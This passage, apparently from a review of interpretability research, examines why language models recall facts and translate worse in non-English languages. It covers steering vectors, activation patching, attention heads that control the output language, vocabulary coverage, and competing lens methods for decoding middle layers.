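For the intervention, they needed a vector that would tell the late layers to translate without adding any particular answer. Suppose that the state at the last token is the sum of an answer part a and a task part t:

h(recall) = a + t_recall

h(translation) = a + t_translation

The translation prompts use the same answers as the recall prompts, so averaging over each set should give the same average answer. Subtracting one average from the other then removes it:

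Δ = average h(translation) − average h(recall) = t_translation − t_recall

The researchers computed a single Δ from prompts across all relations and languages, then added it to the residual stream at the last token of each recall prompt. Layer 21 worked best on a separate validation set.

On the test questions, the vector raised the conversion rate from 39.56% to 67.74%. These figures weight the five languages equally, so the worst ones have a lot of influence. In Chinese, the rate rose from zero, out of about 45 right English answers, to 67.24%. In French, it rose only from 72.39% to 80.67%. If every right English answer counts equally, the overall rate still rises from about 49% to about 69%.

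The English prompts again serve as a control, because their answers need no translation. Without any intervention, when the English answer at layer 21 was right, the final answer was right only 81.29% of the time. So about a fifth of these answers were lost, or were false matches to begin with, for reasons unrelated to the target language. French was not much worse, at 72.39%.

Δ may also contain more than an instruction to translate. The subtraction removes the answer only if the model has found it by layer 21, which it had for just 792 of the 2,385 recall prompts. The average recall state therefore partly reflects the lack of a clear answer, so adding Δ also moves the model towards having one. This fits Lu and colleagues' observation that the lens often showed a nonsensical top token such as "WHAT" before the intervention and a sensible answer such as "mammals" afterwards.

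Some apparent translation failures may be cases where the model took the prompt for the start of a question, which may help explain the very low scores in Chinese. A Chinese sentence that begins "the official language of Canada is" can continue with 什么 ("what"), which makes it an ordinary question. The Japanese and Korean prompts can continue the same way, but the French and Spanish ones can't. Chinese, Japanese and Korean also have the lowest conversion rates. A vector from prompts that end in "Translation:" would also help with this problem, because such prompts call for an immediate answer.

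### The recall vector

The larger group of errors, in which there was no right English answer, needed a different repair. When the prompt is in English, the model first brings the relation to the last position. With "The official religion in Thailand is", the lens shows "religion" there before "Buddhism" replaces it. At layer 16, the relation word ranked first for 43.30% of English prompts but only 32.65% of prompts in other languages.

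Attention steps consist of many parallel units called heads. Lu and colleagues identified the five most important heads for each relation in English. Switching them off considerably impaired the model's handling of non-English prompts it had been getting right, but had almost no effect on those it had been getting wrong. The successful prompts thus depended on much of the same machinery as English, which the failed prompts hardly used.

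Five solved examples in the same language brought both the relation word and the English answer to the top more frequently. The researchers tried to capture this effect in a vector. They ran the training prompts with five examples each, recorded the state at the last token after layer 3, and averaged over all relations and languages:

r = average h_3(prompt with five examples)

They then added 2r to the residual stream at layer 3 for new prompts without examples. Averaging across prompts blurs the individual facts, so r should mainly carry what those prompts have in common, such as the signal that a short factual answer comes next. After this intervention, switching off the English recall heads reduced performance again, which suggests that the vector had reactivated them.

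This table gives accuracy on the test questions, except in its last row.

| | No vector | Translation vector | Recall vector | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 2.39 | 24.70 | 36.25 | 41.83 |
| Japanese | 6.45 | 19.49 | 31.45 | 33.87 |
| Korean | 10.48 | 24.19 | 29.03 | 29.03 |
| French | 46.40 | 47.20 | 46.00 | 48.40 |
| Spanish | 36.16 | 41.20 | 54.00 | 52.80 |
| English | 61.29 | 58.87 | 72.18 | 63.71 |
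| All except English | 20.07 | 31.50 | 39.37 | 41.22 |
| Conversion rate, average of five languages | 39.56 | 67.74 | 61.07 | 61.30 |

Together, the vectors doubled accuracy in languages other than English. The main gains reported in the paper are 37.6 points for the weakest language and 19.04 points on average.

The gains from the two vectors overlap. The translation vector adds 11.4 points outside English when used alone, but fewer than two when added to the recall vector. The recall vector also raises the conversion rate from 39.56% to 61.07%, even though it enters at layer 3, well before the translation stage. In Chinese, it raises the rate from zero to 59.05%. Many of the errors that appear in the last layers therefore have a cause that researchers can remove in the early layers.

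The recall vector also improved English results by almost 11 points, so part of its benefit, as with the shortcut in LLaMA-2 and BLOOM, is unrelated to crossing between languages. That part probably comes from specifying more clearly what kind of continuation the prompt requires.

### Comparison with ordinary methods

Lu and colleagues compared their vectors with three more familiar methods. One was an explicit translation pipeline, which did worse than the vectors. The same small model did all three steps and made mistakes at each. It mistook the book *Notre-Dame de Paris* for the cathedral and gave its original language as Latin. It also correctly answered that Hebrew is an Afro-Asiatic language, but then used a nonstandard Chinese name for the family, which the scoring rejected. Because the model was a weak translator, this comparison is a poor test of translation pipelines in general.

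Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples of the task, gave higher overall accuracy than the vectors, though the vectors came close in Chinese, Japanese and Korean and were competitive when the test relations were absent from the training data. Prompts with five solved examples also did better than the vectors. The researchers say this is to be expected because the examples give the model specific information about the language and the relation. They also note that users can't always supply five examples to look up one fact.

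Wang and colleagues had less success with fine-tuning. They trained on 25 facts per relation in each language and list an average of 72.26% for LLaMA-2, slightly above its 71.47% before training. But their scores for the individual languages average only about 68.5%, which would mean that training made the model worse. BLOOM's score fell from 43.24% to 31.73%. They suspect overfitting, where a model learns the training examples too closely to do well on new ones.

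Five examples in the prompt improve the answers without changing the model's weights, so the model must already have had the knowledge and vocabulary it uses with them. This agrees with the claim that the model has abilities its poor answers don't show. But the examples affect the whole process, from reading the prompt to writing the answer, so their success gives no particular reason to blame the last layers.

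### Putting the English name in the question

A simpler intervention changes only the input. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, tested 12 newer models on KLAR and added the subject's English name in parentheses. For example, in a Japanese question about the capital of France, フランス became フランス (France). Every prompt also contained three solved examples, so confusion about the format should have mattered less than in Lu and colleagues' prompts.

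Accuracy rose in all 12 models, from 71% to 76% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 43% to 56% in OLMo-2-13B, which was trained mainly on English text. Replacing the Japanese name with the English one helped slightly less. Under the lens, the right answer ranked higher in several languages at once, especially in later layers. An error that disappears when the question contains "France" is unlikely to have started in the last layers, although it becomes visible there.

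Liu and colleagues also had the models translate the subjects and answers of the KLAR facts. For almost every pair of languages, models translated the answers correctly at least as often as they answered the questions correctly in both languages. Translation ability thus seems to set a rough ceiling on consistent recall, as one would expect if a model has to express the answer in the target language. But models generally stayed well below that ceiling. Llama-3.1-8B successfully translated the subject or the answer in at least one direction for 99% of the facts, but it answered correctly in both languages for only 60%.

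Names are a particular problem when the writing system changes. Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, analysed how well reasoning models answer questions about local knowledge from around the world. After they controlled for question difficulty and model ability, a difference in script predicted failure better than a difference in language or language family. Giving the models the key names in the source language helped most with questions that crossed scripts.

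### Different languages fail in different ways

The translation-barrier hypothesis treats a correct concept expressed in the wrong words as one kind of error, but the wrong answers fall into several kinds. *PolyFact* (von Rad, Arts and colleagues, 2026) examined the wrong answers given by OLMo-2-7B, a smaller relative of the model that gained so much from English names. OLMo-2-7B scored 62.9% on KLAR in English, 9.8% in Chinese and 7.9% in Arabic.

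The most common failure in every language was an incoherent answer, such as a random number, the word "what" or a mixture of languages. The next most common failure depended on the script. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, the model frequently gave the right answer in English. When asked in Spanish, for example, it ranked "London" highly in the later layers but never ranked *Londres* first. Russian followed the same pattern, which the researchers attribute to how the model splits Russian words into tokens. In languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Japanese, the model more often gave a wrong answer in the right language.

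Answering "London" instead of *Londres* is close to the failure the hypothesis describes, except that *Londres* is not a difficult word. Von Rad and colleagues doubt that the model lacked the Spanish name of such a prominent city, and suspect that its training had tied Spanish too closely to English. They attribute the wrong facts in Chinese and Arabic to the model's representations of those languages being too far from those that hold its English knowledge. Training the model to answer consistently across languages helped mostly by reducing the incoherent answers.

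## How the last layers settle the output language

The Spanish question answered with "London" and the Chinese question answered with "Toronto" both count as errors, but the first answer is in the wrong language and the second names the wrong city. Neither final accuracy nor TLP distinguishes between these errors. Similarly, if a model has to translate *gato* into Marathi, the English word "cat" and the Marathi word for "dog" count as equally wrong, even though the first keeps the meaning and only the second is in Marathi.

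### Answers in the wrong language

*Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (Marchisio, Ko and colleagues, 2024) gave the first kind of error its current name, language confusion. A model might answer an Arabic prompt entirely in English, switch to English for a few lines, or drop a single foreign word into an Arabic sentence. Machine translation researchers already knew the problem as off-target translation, as *OLA* (2026) points out.

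Marchisio and colleagues tested models in 15 languages and counted the replies in which every line was in the right language. When the prompt was in the same language as the expected reply, Llama 3 70B passed 46.0% of the time and its successor, Llama 3.1 70B, passed 99.0% of the time. When an English prompt asked for a reply in another language, the rates were 30.3% and 81.4%. The two models are the same size, so training must account for most of the improvement.

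Newer models still make this error. Tamo and colleagues found that Qwen-3-32B often answered accurately but in the wrong language, especially when the prompt mixed languages. *TLPO* (2026) measured language confusion in four small models, including Qwen3-8B. It reported results with stray English counted as an error and with it allowed, because an English term sometimes preserves a precise meaning.

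A model can also default to a wrong language other than English. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) had gemma-3-4b-pt, a small Google model, translate English into Kashmiri. For one set of sentences that the model translated badly, a language classifier labelled 91.8% of the outputs as Hindi. Both languages were written in the Devanagari script, so the classifier may have mistaken some Kashmiri for Hindi.

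Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, looked for the point where the switch fails in Llama3-8B. In each reply that strayed into the wrong language, they replaced the first wrong-language token with the token that a multilingually trained version of the model had chosen. Replacing this one token raised the share of replies entirely in the right language from 36.5% to 68.9%.

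The tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer, showed that English dominated the middle layers whether or not the model went on to reply in the right language. The target language overtook English in the last few layers only when the reply used the right language. That difference was bound to appear, so the similarity in the middle layers is more informative.

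### Copying a successful state into a failing translation

Activation patching can test whether a state controls the output language. In *Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024), Dumas, Wendler and colleagues gave LLaMA-2 7B two prompts. One was for translating the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other was for translating the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the state at the last token of the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time.

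When they did this in the first 12 layers, the model still wrote 柠檬, the Chinese word for "lemon". In the next few layers, up to about layer 16, it tended to write *limone*, which is "lemon" in Italian. After that it wrote *libro*, "book" in Italian. The state at the last token therefore carried the output language before it carried the concept. The language also came before the answer in the factual-recall experiments of *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*

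Qian and Scherrer extended this approach to whole sentences and to failed translations. They looked for content that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. For example, they had the model translate the Kashmiri and Hindi versions of the same sentences into English, and scored the translations from 0 to 1 with an automatic metric. They kept the 550 sentences that scored below 0.50 from Kashmiri and at least 0.90 from Hindi.

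They built 22 such pairs of directions:

- In seven pairs, the target language is the same, as in the Kashmiri and Hindi example. Patching cannot change the language here, so any improvement must come from content.
- In nine pairs, the source language is the same, such as English into Nynorsk (one of the two written forms of Norwegian) and English into Swedish. These isolate the choice of target language.
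- In six pairs, both languages differ, such as Kashmiri into Chinese and Hindi into English.

Each prompt contains five solved examples and ends with the name of the target language and a colon. Qian and Scherrer changed the state at that colon in the failing run, one layer at a time and only while the model produced its first token. They left every other position unchanged, so the model could still read the original source sentence, examples and language name.

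They used four kinds of replacement, or donor:

| Donor | New state at the colon | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Matched | the successful run's state for the same sentence | content and shared signals together |
| Shuffled | a successful run's state for a different sentence | shared signals, with the wrong content |
| Mean | the average of all successful states, rescaled to a normal length | shared signals, with individual content averaged out |
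| Difference | the failing state plus (average successful state − average failing state) | whether one fixed direction is enough, with the failing run's own content left in place |

If all four donors have the same effect at some layer, the effect must come from something the successful runs share, such as their target language. If the matched donor does better than the shuffled one, the state also carries the content of the particular sentence.

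### English, then content, then the target language

The first test used the six pairs in which the successful direction has English as its target and the failing one does not. Qian and Scherrer compared the output with a correct English translation, using chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap in characters and words. These are the gains over the unpatched output in gemma-3-4b-pt, which has 34 layers:

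| Layer | Matched | Shuffled | Mean | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 8.0 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| 16 | 28.5 | 28.5 | 31.8 | 29.4 |

Patching before layer 15 had almost no effect. With patching at layers 15 and 16, the model began to write English, whether or not the donor came from the right sentence. Even with a shuffled donor, the model translated the sentence in the failing prompt, because the donor supplied a signal to write English and later layers still had access to that sentence.

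The donor's content affected the score from layer 17 onward. In the seven pairs with the same target language, the matched donor raised the score by 1.79 points at that layer, while the shuffled donor lowered it by 2.35. At layer 16, they differed by only 0.43 points. The improvement from the matched donor is small, perhaps because the patch changes a single vector and the model still has to get the rest of the sentence from a source it processes poorly.

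A reading-comprehension test gave a clearer result. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that the model got wrong in one language and right in another, then patched the state at the end of the prompt. With the matched donor, accuracy rose from 0.22 at layer 16 to 0.71 at layer 17. With the shuffled and mean donors, it levelled off at 0.26 and 0.24, close to chance. Because the answers were letters, the test confirms when content becomes available but not whether an English signal came first.

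When the successful direction had another target language, such as Chinese, Hindi or Russian, patching mostly began to change the output language later, at layers 22 to 24, and it worked less often. At best, patching changed 44% of outputs from Khmer to Chinese, 12% from Nynorsk to Swedish and 8% from Ukrainian to Russian, compared with 68% to 94% for the pairs with English. These changes alone would be weak evidence that the target language is settled at about layer 24.

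Logit lens results support the idea that the last layers settle the output language. When the model translated English into Russian without patching, Cyrillic tokens had a combined probability of 5% to 10% up to layer 23, 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the last layer. Letters that distinguish Nynorsk from Swedish, or Ukrainian from Russian, also became more probable only from layer 24.

Qian and Scherrer call the early signal an English default, though German behaved like English in their tests. In an appendix, they describe it as a default towards English and other high-resource languages written in the Latin alphabet.

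"Default" may also be the wrong word. If every run carried the same English signal at layer 16, replacing one run's state with another's would not change the output language. Since it did, the failing runs must already have differed from the successful ones in a way that affected whether they answered in English. The patching results alone would fit an early choice between English and other languages, followed by a choice among the others.

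The lens provides better evidence for a default. During translation from English into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the end. Using English as the source language may have strengthened the effect.

### Two more models

The same order appeared in Qwen3.5-9B and Llama-3.1-8B:

| | gemma-3-4b-pt | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
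|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| English signal | 16 | 18 | 13 |
| Content | 17 | 19 | 14 |
| Specific target language | 24 | 28 | 24 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, matched donor | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Reading accuracy at the last layer, shuffled donor | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.23 |

In each model, the English signal and content are only one layer apart. In Llama they overlap slightly, since the English signal builds up over layers 10 to 13 and the matched donor already does a little better than the shuffled one at layer 13. Content and the specific target language are seven to ten layers apart.

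### Looking for a language switch with sparse autoencoders

Qian and Scherrer next asked whether a few identifiable components carry the English signal. They used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ b + a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …

Here b is a constant vector, each d is a direction, called a feature, and each a is the strength of the corresponding feature. Most strengths are zero. For gemma-3-4b-pt, the dictionary had about 262,000 features, and only 100 to 150 were active at a time. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as text in Swedish.

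The 50 most relevant features captured only part of the English signal. At layer 13, they explained 80% of the variance in the difference between successful and failing states. At layers 15 and 16, where that difference controls the switch to English, the top 50 explained only about half. Adding the features associated with the successful direction, removing those associated with the failing one, or doing both produced English in only 0% to 5% of outputs, compared with 76% to 97% when the complete donor states were used.

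For closely related languages, by contrast, changing the selected features did not change the output language, even though 50 features at layers 24 and 25 captured 91% to 95% of the difference between Nynorsk and Swedish or between Ukrainian and Russian. Even patching in the complete matched state changed the language in only 6% to 7% of cases, compared with 0% to 3% without patching. The information is easy to find at the last token, but the output language may depend on other positions or on several layers at once. A feature that reliably responds to Swedish therefore does not necessarily control whether the model writes in Swedish.

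Tests with the autoencoder also separately supported the finding about when content is set. Removing the sentence-specific features from the matched donor improved the English output by 4.60 points at layer 16, but worsened it by 3.58 points at layer 17 and by 18.48 points at layer 28.

These results come mainly from one model. The autoencoders reconstructed 90% to 96% of the hidden state in gemma-3-4b-pt, but only 45% to 73% in Qwen and 26% to 55% in Llama. Because so much of the state is missing in Qwen and Llama, the failure to find a language switch in them is weak evidence that none exists.

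### Does the model solve the task before it chooses a language?

In the simplest version of the translation-barrier hypothesis, a model determines the content of its answer before the language. The late appearance of Russian or Swedish fits that order and agrees with what Wendler and colleagues saw through the logit lens. However, an English signal that appears before the content does not fit, and neither does Dumas and colleagues' finding that the model's internal state encoded the language, Italian, before the concept, "book".

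However, both studies patched the last token of the prompt. The model may have worked out the meaning of the source sentence at earlier positions and only copied it to the last token at layer 17. Qian and Scherrer note that their method shows what information is available at one position, but not where the model computed it. So the English signal comes before the content at the last token, but perhaps not in the model as a whole.

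The hypothesis can account for this if it allows the output language to play a role before the last layers. In this version, some information about the output language appears early, the content follows, and the last layers determine the specific language and the words. This would also help explain why the target language affected intermediate accuracy in the word-translation experiment.

On this account, a model can have the right content and still answer in English because the later layers fail to override the early signal. Qian and Scherrer suggest that some failures in low-resource languages may come from how and when the model selects a language. They chose the failing sentences by score and did not sort them by cause, so their experiments don't show how many failures come from language selection.

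### Separate parts for language and meaning

If models choose a language and express a meaning through separate mechanisms, it should be possible to damage one without the other. Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Translation Heads*, using models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families to translate between English and ten other languages.

Researchers gave each model five translated examples, altered in one of two ways. To remove information about the target language, they used correct translations in a mixture of languages. To remove information about the task of translating, they kept the target language but replaced the translations with unrelated sentences. They then used activation patching to find the attention heads that mattered most in each case.

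About 1% of attention heads were mainly responsible for setting the output language, and a largely separate 1% for translating the meaning. Switching off the language heads in Gemma-3-12B while it translated from English made it change languages within a sentence, which is roughly a wrong-language error. Switching off the translation heads instead made it repeat the source or translate badly, which is roughly a wrong-word error.

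English was an exception. When it was the target, the model kept writing it with either group switched off, although the translations got much worse. Lasnier and colleagues conclude that English is a strong default that the language heads have to override. Their result is more direct evidence for a default than Qian and Scherrer's patching results.

Both studies also used the model gemma-3-4b-pt. For translation from English into French, its two most important language heads are in layers 17 and 24, close to where Qian and Scherrer found the early English signal and the late choice of target language. This closeness could be a coincidence, since the comparison covers only one translation direction.

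Work on images separates the choice of answer from the choice of language even more clearly, because there is no source word to copy. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) showed coloured shapes to Qwen3-VL-8B and asked it in English, German, French or Chinese which shape had a given colour. One group of attention heads read the shape from the image. When the researchers replaced the output of these heads with their output for a different image and a question in a different language, the model named the shape from the other image in 82.0% of cases, but always in the language of the original question.

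A second group of 16 attention heads, in layers 19 to 35 of 36, controlled the output language. Replacing their output changed the language in 95.3% of cases and never changed the shape. The feed-forward steps in the late layers then combined the shape and the language into a word. With ordinary photographs, fixing these 16 heads at their average values for English turned 96.5% of non-English answers into English.

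This is close to the translation stage that Bafna and colleagues propose, which turns a concept into a word. But the model named the shapes correctly every time in all four languages before any intervention, so the experiment can show how the last step works when it succeeds, but not why it fails in Marathi.

### Why the words can still be wrong

A model that has settled on Tamil still has to spell Tamil words, and its vocabulary may contain few suitable tokens. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, an earlier study by the same researchers, introduced a measure of this called the Token Activation Rate (TAR). They split text in a language into tokens with a model's own software, and count the different tokens:

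TAR = (number of different tokens that appear in the text) / (number of tokens in the vocabulary)

For 3,000 Arabic sentences, this gives 2,469 of the 151,669 tokens in Qwen3-4B's vocabulary, or 1.63%. Khmer, Tamil and Hebrew had particularly low rates in nearly every model.

A low rate often means that the software builds words out of short pieces, so the model must make more predictions per word and has more chances to make a mistake. If each token had an independent 90% chance of being right, the model would produce a one-token word correctly 90% of the time but a five-token word only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). Real errors are not independent, so this calculation is only an illustration.

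Qian and Scherrer compared TAR with translation quality in 22 language pairs. The correlation was significant in every case except DeepSeek-V3.2 in chat mode, which had the lowest value, 0.32. Llama-3.2-3B had the highest, 0.72. Factors other than vocabulary also mattered. Translations from Chinese into French scored lower than those from French into Italian, although all three languages had high rates. Greater differences in grammar also went with lower scores in many models.

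The evidence that models fail at wording the answer is weaker than these correlations suggest. For each language pair, the researchers added the rates of the source and target languages, so a low total can reflect trouble reading the source as well as trouble writing the target language. Khmer to English, for example, is one of the pairs with clearly low scores, but Khmer is weakly supported and English is the best-supported target of all.

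TAR is also a property of the vocabulary and the sample text, so it does not measure which tokens a model uses when it writes or what happens in its last layers. Qian and Scherrer use it as a stand-in for the amount of training text, and checked this against two models with published language shares. The rank correlations were 0.77 and 0.67, with large exceptions. In bloomz-7b1, Tamil had about seven times as much training text as Gujarati but a lower TAR. A low TAR may therefore accompany poor translations because the vocabulary is unsuitable, because the model has seen little of the language, or both. Qian and Scherrer say they have found a correlation, not a cause.

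Qian and Scherrer found that four reasoning models tended to write longer reasoning traces when the target language had a low TAR (a correlation of −0.26), and two further models showed the same tendency. They suggest that the models are compensating for limited support in the target language. It is unclear whether the longer traces help. Across language pairs, they went with larger improvements over the non-reasoning version in Qwen3-4B (a correlation of 0.79), but with smaller improvements or losses in DeepSeek-V3.2 (−0.98).

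Results for Wolof, a West African language, suggest that the alphabet is not the only problem, since Wolof uses Latin letters, which every model's vocabulary covers well. Lasnier and colleagues compared the average outputs of the most important language head and translation head across translation directions. For both heads, directions involving Wolof had the lowest similarity to the rest, by about 0.3 on the cosine scale. The heads for meaning worked almost interchangeably across directions, except in those involving Wolof. The researchers attribute this to the small amount of Wolof in the training text. For such a language, the model may lack both the words and a clear signal for which language to write. A weak signal could also explain a result for Kashmiri in the patching experiments, where even donors with the wrong content pushed gemma-3-4b-pt into another language at layer 17.

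## What early decoding can and cannot show

Much of the evidence for an internal translation step comes from words that researchers decode from middle layers. The logit lens always ranks some token first, but the vocabulary has no token for a language-neutral concept, so the lens cannot show one directly. The lens also reads middle layers with an output matrix that training fitted to the last layer.

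### Why a neutral state can look English

Training a model mostly on English adjusts the unembedding rows for English tokens far more often than those for other tokens. If this makes the English rows longer, or aligns them better with the concepts their tokens name, early decoding can rank an English word first even when the hidden state is language-neutral.

Suppose each vector has two entries, one for the concept of a flower and one for the language, where positive numbers mean English and negative numbers mean Chinese. The row for "flower" is (1.5, 1) and the row for 花 is (1, −1). A state of (2, 0) contains the concept but no language. Without the rescaling step, this state scores 3 for "flower" and 2 for 花, so the lens gives "flower" a probability of 73%. "Flower" would still score higher if the state leaned slightly towards Chinese, until the language entry reached −0.5, where the two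 words tie.

A bias of this kind would favour whichever language dominates the training text. Wu and colleagues found Chinese in the middle layers of Baichuan-2, which could mean either that the model actually pivots through Chinese or that its middle states are language-neutral and the matrix used to decode them is biased towards Chinese.

### Other ways to read a middle layer

The tuned lens corrects for the difference in format between layers. For each layer i, researchers train a matrix A_i and a constant vector b_i so that the reading comes as close as possible to the model's final output:

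p_i = softmax(W_U norm(A_i h_i + b_i))

This training goal can make the tuned lens hide an English phase. If the model is about to write 花, the lens's training counts "flower" as a mistake, even if it correctly describes the middle layer. An English phase that appears despite this training is therefore better evidence than one from the logit lens. Nie and colleagues found such a phase in Llama3-8B with the tuned lens.

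Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which measures effects instead of predicting the output. A small change to a middle-layer state at position t changes the last-layer vectors at that position and at every later one. The researchers average the Jacobian matrix of this effect over many texts and positions:

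J_i = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_i(t), over texts, positions t and positions t′ ≥ t

p_i = softmax(W_U norm(J_i h_i))

The lens uses a single matrix per layer for all relations and languages, unlike Wang and colleagues' shortcut, which also uses Jacobians. Gurnee and colleagues computed the lens by averaging over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens. Its top words for a state are the words that state tends to make the model write, now or later, in texts like those, so they depend on which texts were chosen.

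The third alternative does without the output matrix. Researchers collect hidden states while a model reads text in each of several languages, and fit a bell-shaped cloud, called a Gaussian distribution, to the states for each language. If g_L(h) is the density of language L's cloud at a new state h, then the probability of that language is

q(L) = g_L(h) / (sum of g_K(h) over all candidate languages K)

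This cluster probe measures whether a state resembles those the model has when it reads, say, Turkish. That resemblance is weak evidence about the language of any answer the state may contain. As Martins and Dunn's classifier showed, language can be easy to detect in every layer without being what most of the vector represents. The probe also has to divide 100% of the probability among the candidate languages, even when the state resembles none of them.

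### Three probes on the same hidden states

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* applied the logit lens, the tuned lens and the cluster probe to the same states, in up to 12 models and 27 languages. It ranked the models by their accuracy on INCLUDE, a multilingual set of questions about regional knowledge. LLaMA-2-7B scored 27.7%, Aya-23-8B 40.1% and Apertus-8B 53.1%.

They began with single-word tasks and a score for each language, like those of Wendler and colleagues. In these tests, English competed most strongly with the target language in LLaMA-2, less in Aya-23, and least in Apertus, where the target language's score also rose earlier.

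One would expect this trend if more balanced training reduces the role of English, but the measurement has a flaw. Unlike Wendler and colleagues, the researchers kept words that begin with the same token in English and the target language, so for French or Spanish some probability can count for both languages. Shared beginnings should matter much less for Arabic or Chinese. The three models also split words differently, so the size of the error may vary between them.

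The next tests had no fixed answer to look for. The researchers took 882 INCLUDE questions in ten non-English languages and examined the states halfway through each question. They used the two lenses to decode short continuations from a middle layer, which a language identification program then labelled. With the cluster probe, they computed the probabilities directly.

The logit lens gave English a much larger share of the probability here than in the single-word tests. The tuned lens shifted probability towards the language of the question, as expected from its training. The cluster probe also favoured that language and gave English less than the logit lens did. This gap was largest in moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1, especially from halfway to three quarters of the way through the layers. In Apertus, the logit lens and the cluster probe both gave English little probability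 in the late layers.

The researchers conclude that the output matrix "retains a stronger English bias" than the hidden states themselves. They did not test whether the frequency of English tokens causes this bias. The lens could also be detecting an upcoming English answer, which the cluster probe is not designed to find. A state could resemble Turkish input and still favour an English word, and then both readings would be correct. Because the probes measure different things, their disagreement is weaker evidence against either one than it would be if they measured the same thing.

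The cluster probe also assigned some questions to English. In Aya-23, the share assigned to English rose sharply in some layers and then fell again. In LLaMA-2, the questions that left their own language's cluster went partly to English and partly to other languages. The probe does not use the output matrix, so the matrix cannot be the whole explanation for English in the middle layers. However, the clusters came from ordinary sentences rather than exam questions, which may have affected the assignments.

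In Apertus, nearly all such questions were assigned to languages other than English. No single language had a high probability until the late layers, so the states may have resembled several languages about equally, and the assigned language was not necessarily a pivot. In OLMo-2, a model trained mainly on English, by contrast, one language was clearly more probable than the others in almost every layer.

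The researchers also followed OLMo-2 and Apertus through training, from about 210 billion to 4 trillion tokens. In OLMo-2, the clouds separated the languages clearly from the first checkpoint, but the decoded language became clear only after the first 20% to 30% of training. In Apertus, both readings changed sharply between about 20% and 40% of training. The two kinds of probe seldom agreed on the leading language at any point in either model. Subject matter and instruction tuning had little effect on the results.

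Nobody knows the true language of a middle layer, if it has one, so comparing the probes cannot show which one is right. The researchers also did not intervene on the states. The 27 languages they studied include no very low-resource ones, where the translation-barrier hypothesis matters most.

### English words behind a Chinese answer

Gurnee and colleagues did intervene. They used the Jacobian lens to study a small set of representations that Anthropic's Claude models can report on and reason with. In one example, they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Chinese for the opposite of 小 ("small"). It answered 大 ("big"), and the lens showed the English words "big" and "bigger" in the middle layers alongside the Chinese answer. The lens also showed the word "Chinese".

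The logit lens gave a similar sequence on this prompt, with "opposite" first, then "big" or "large", then the answer. The tuned lens tended to skip to the final output. "Big" still appeared, but only at lower ranks, so a researcher who looked only at the top word could have missed the English words.

To test whether the model used the English words, the researchers exchanged "big" for "long" and "bigger" for "longer". Each word has a lens vector, which is its row of W_U J_i. For a pair of words, let V be the matrix with their two lens vectors as columns. The researchers find the coordinates c of the state h along these vectors, swap the two numbers, and leave the rest of the state alone:

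h′ = h + V (c_swapped − c)

If the state had 3 units of "big" and 0.5 units of "long", after the swap it has 0.5 units of "big" and 3 units of "long". Claude then answered 长, the Chinese word for "long".

Similar swaps to those in the antonym test also worked on a larger set of 50 factual questions with an unstated middle step. One question was how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Replacing the unstated "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Over the whole set, the swap produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and in 54% with the smaller Haiku 4.5.

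The researchers take the Chinese example as a sign that the model in some sense "thinks in English" in its middle layers and separately represents the language it has to answer in.

### London or 伦敦

In *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), He, Shen and colleagues dispute that English words in a reading show that the model is computing in English. They fitted separate Jacobian lenses to English and Chinese texts, then applied both to the same hidden states in two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Ministral-3-8B.

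One prompt stated in Chinese that the capital of China is Beijing and asked for the capital of the UK. At layer 26 of Qwen, the lens fitted on English text gave "London", and the lens fitted on Chinese text gave 伦敦, the Chinese name for London. Both lenses decoded the same hidden state, so the difference must come from the text used to fit them.

The toy example from earlier suggests how this can happen. In English text, a concept in a middle layer usually leads to an English word, so the average effect of the later layers is to add some English. In Chinese text, they add some Chinese. Suppose the two fitted lenses add 1 and −1 to the language entry of the neutral state (2, 0):

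| Lens | State after the lens's correction | Score for "flower" | Score for 花 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | (2, 0) | 3 | 2 |
| Fitted on English | (2, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Fitted on Chinese | (2, −1) | 2 | 3 |

To see how often real readings change, He and colleagues used 100 texts per lens and 80 test prompts (90 for the comparison with German). They also fitted pairs of lenses to separate sets of texts in the same language to measure how much readings vary when only the sample of texts changes. The percentages below are in layer order.

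| Model | Fitting languages | Layers | Different top word (%) | Same main feature (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and Chinese | 21, 24, 26, 29 | 80, 66, 51, 62 | 26, 70, 75, 70 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | English and German | 21, 24, 26, 29 | 80, 78, 50, 29 | 36, 63, 81, 80 |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and Chinese | 22, 26, 28, 31 | 100, 85, 66, 64 | 44, 78, 76, 66 |
| Ministral-3-8B | English and English | 22, 26, 28, 31 | 8, 1, 1, 4 | 96, 98, 98, 99 |
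| Ministral-3-8B | Chinese and Chinese | 22, 26, 28, 31 | 10, 6, 2, 5 | 84, 95, 99, 99 |

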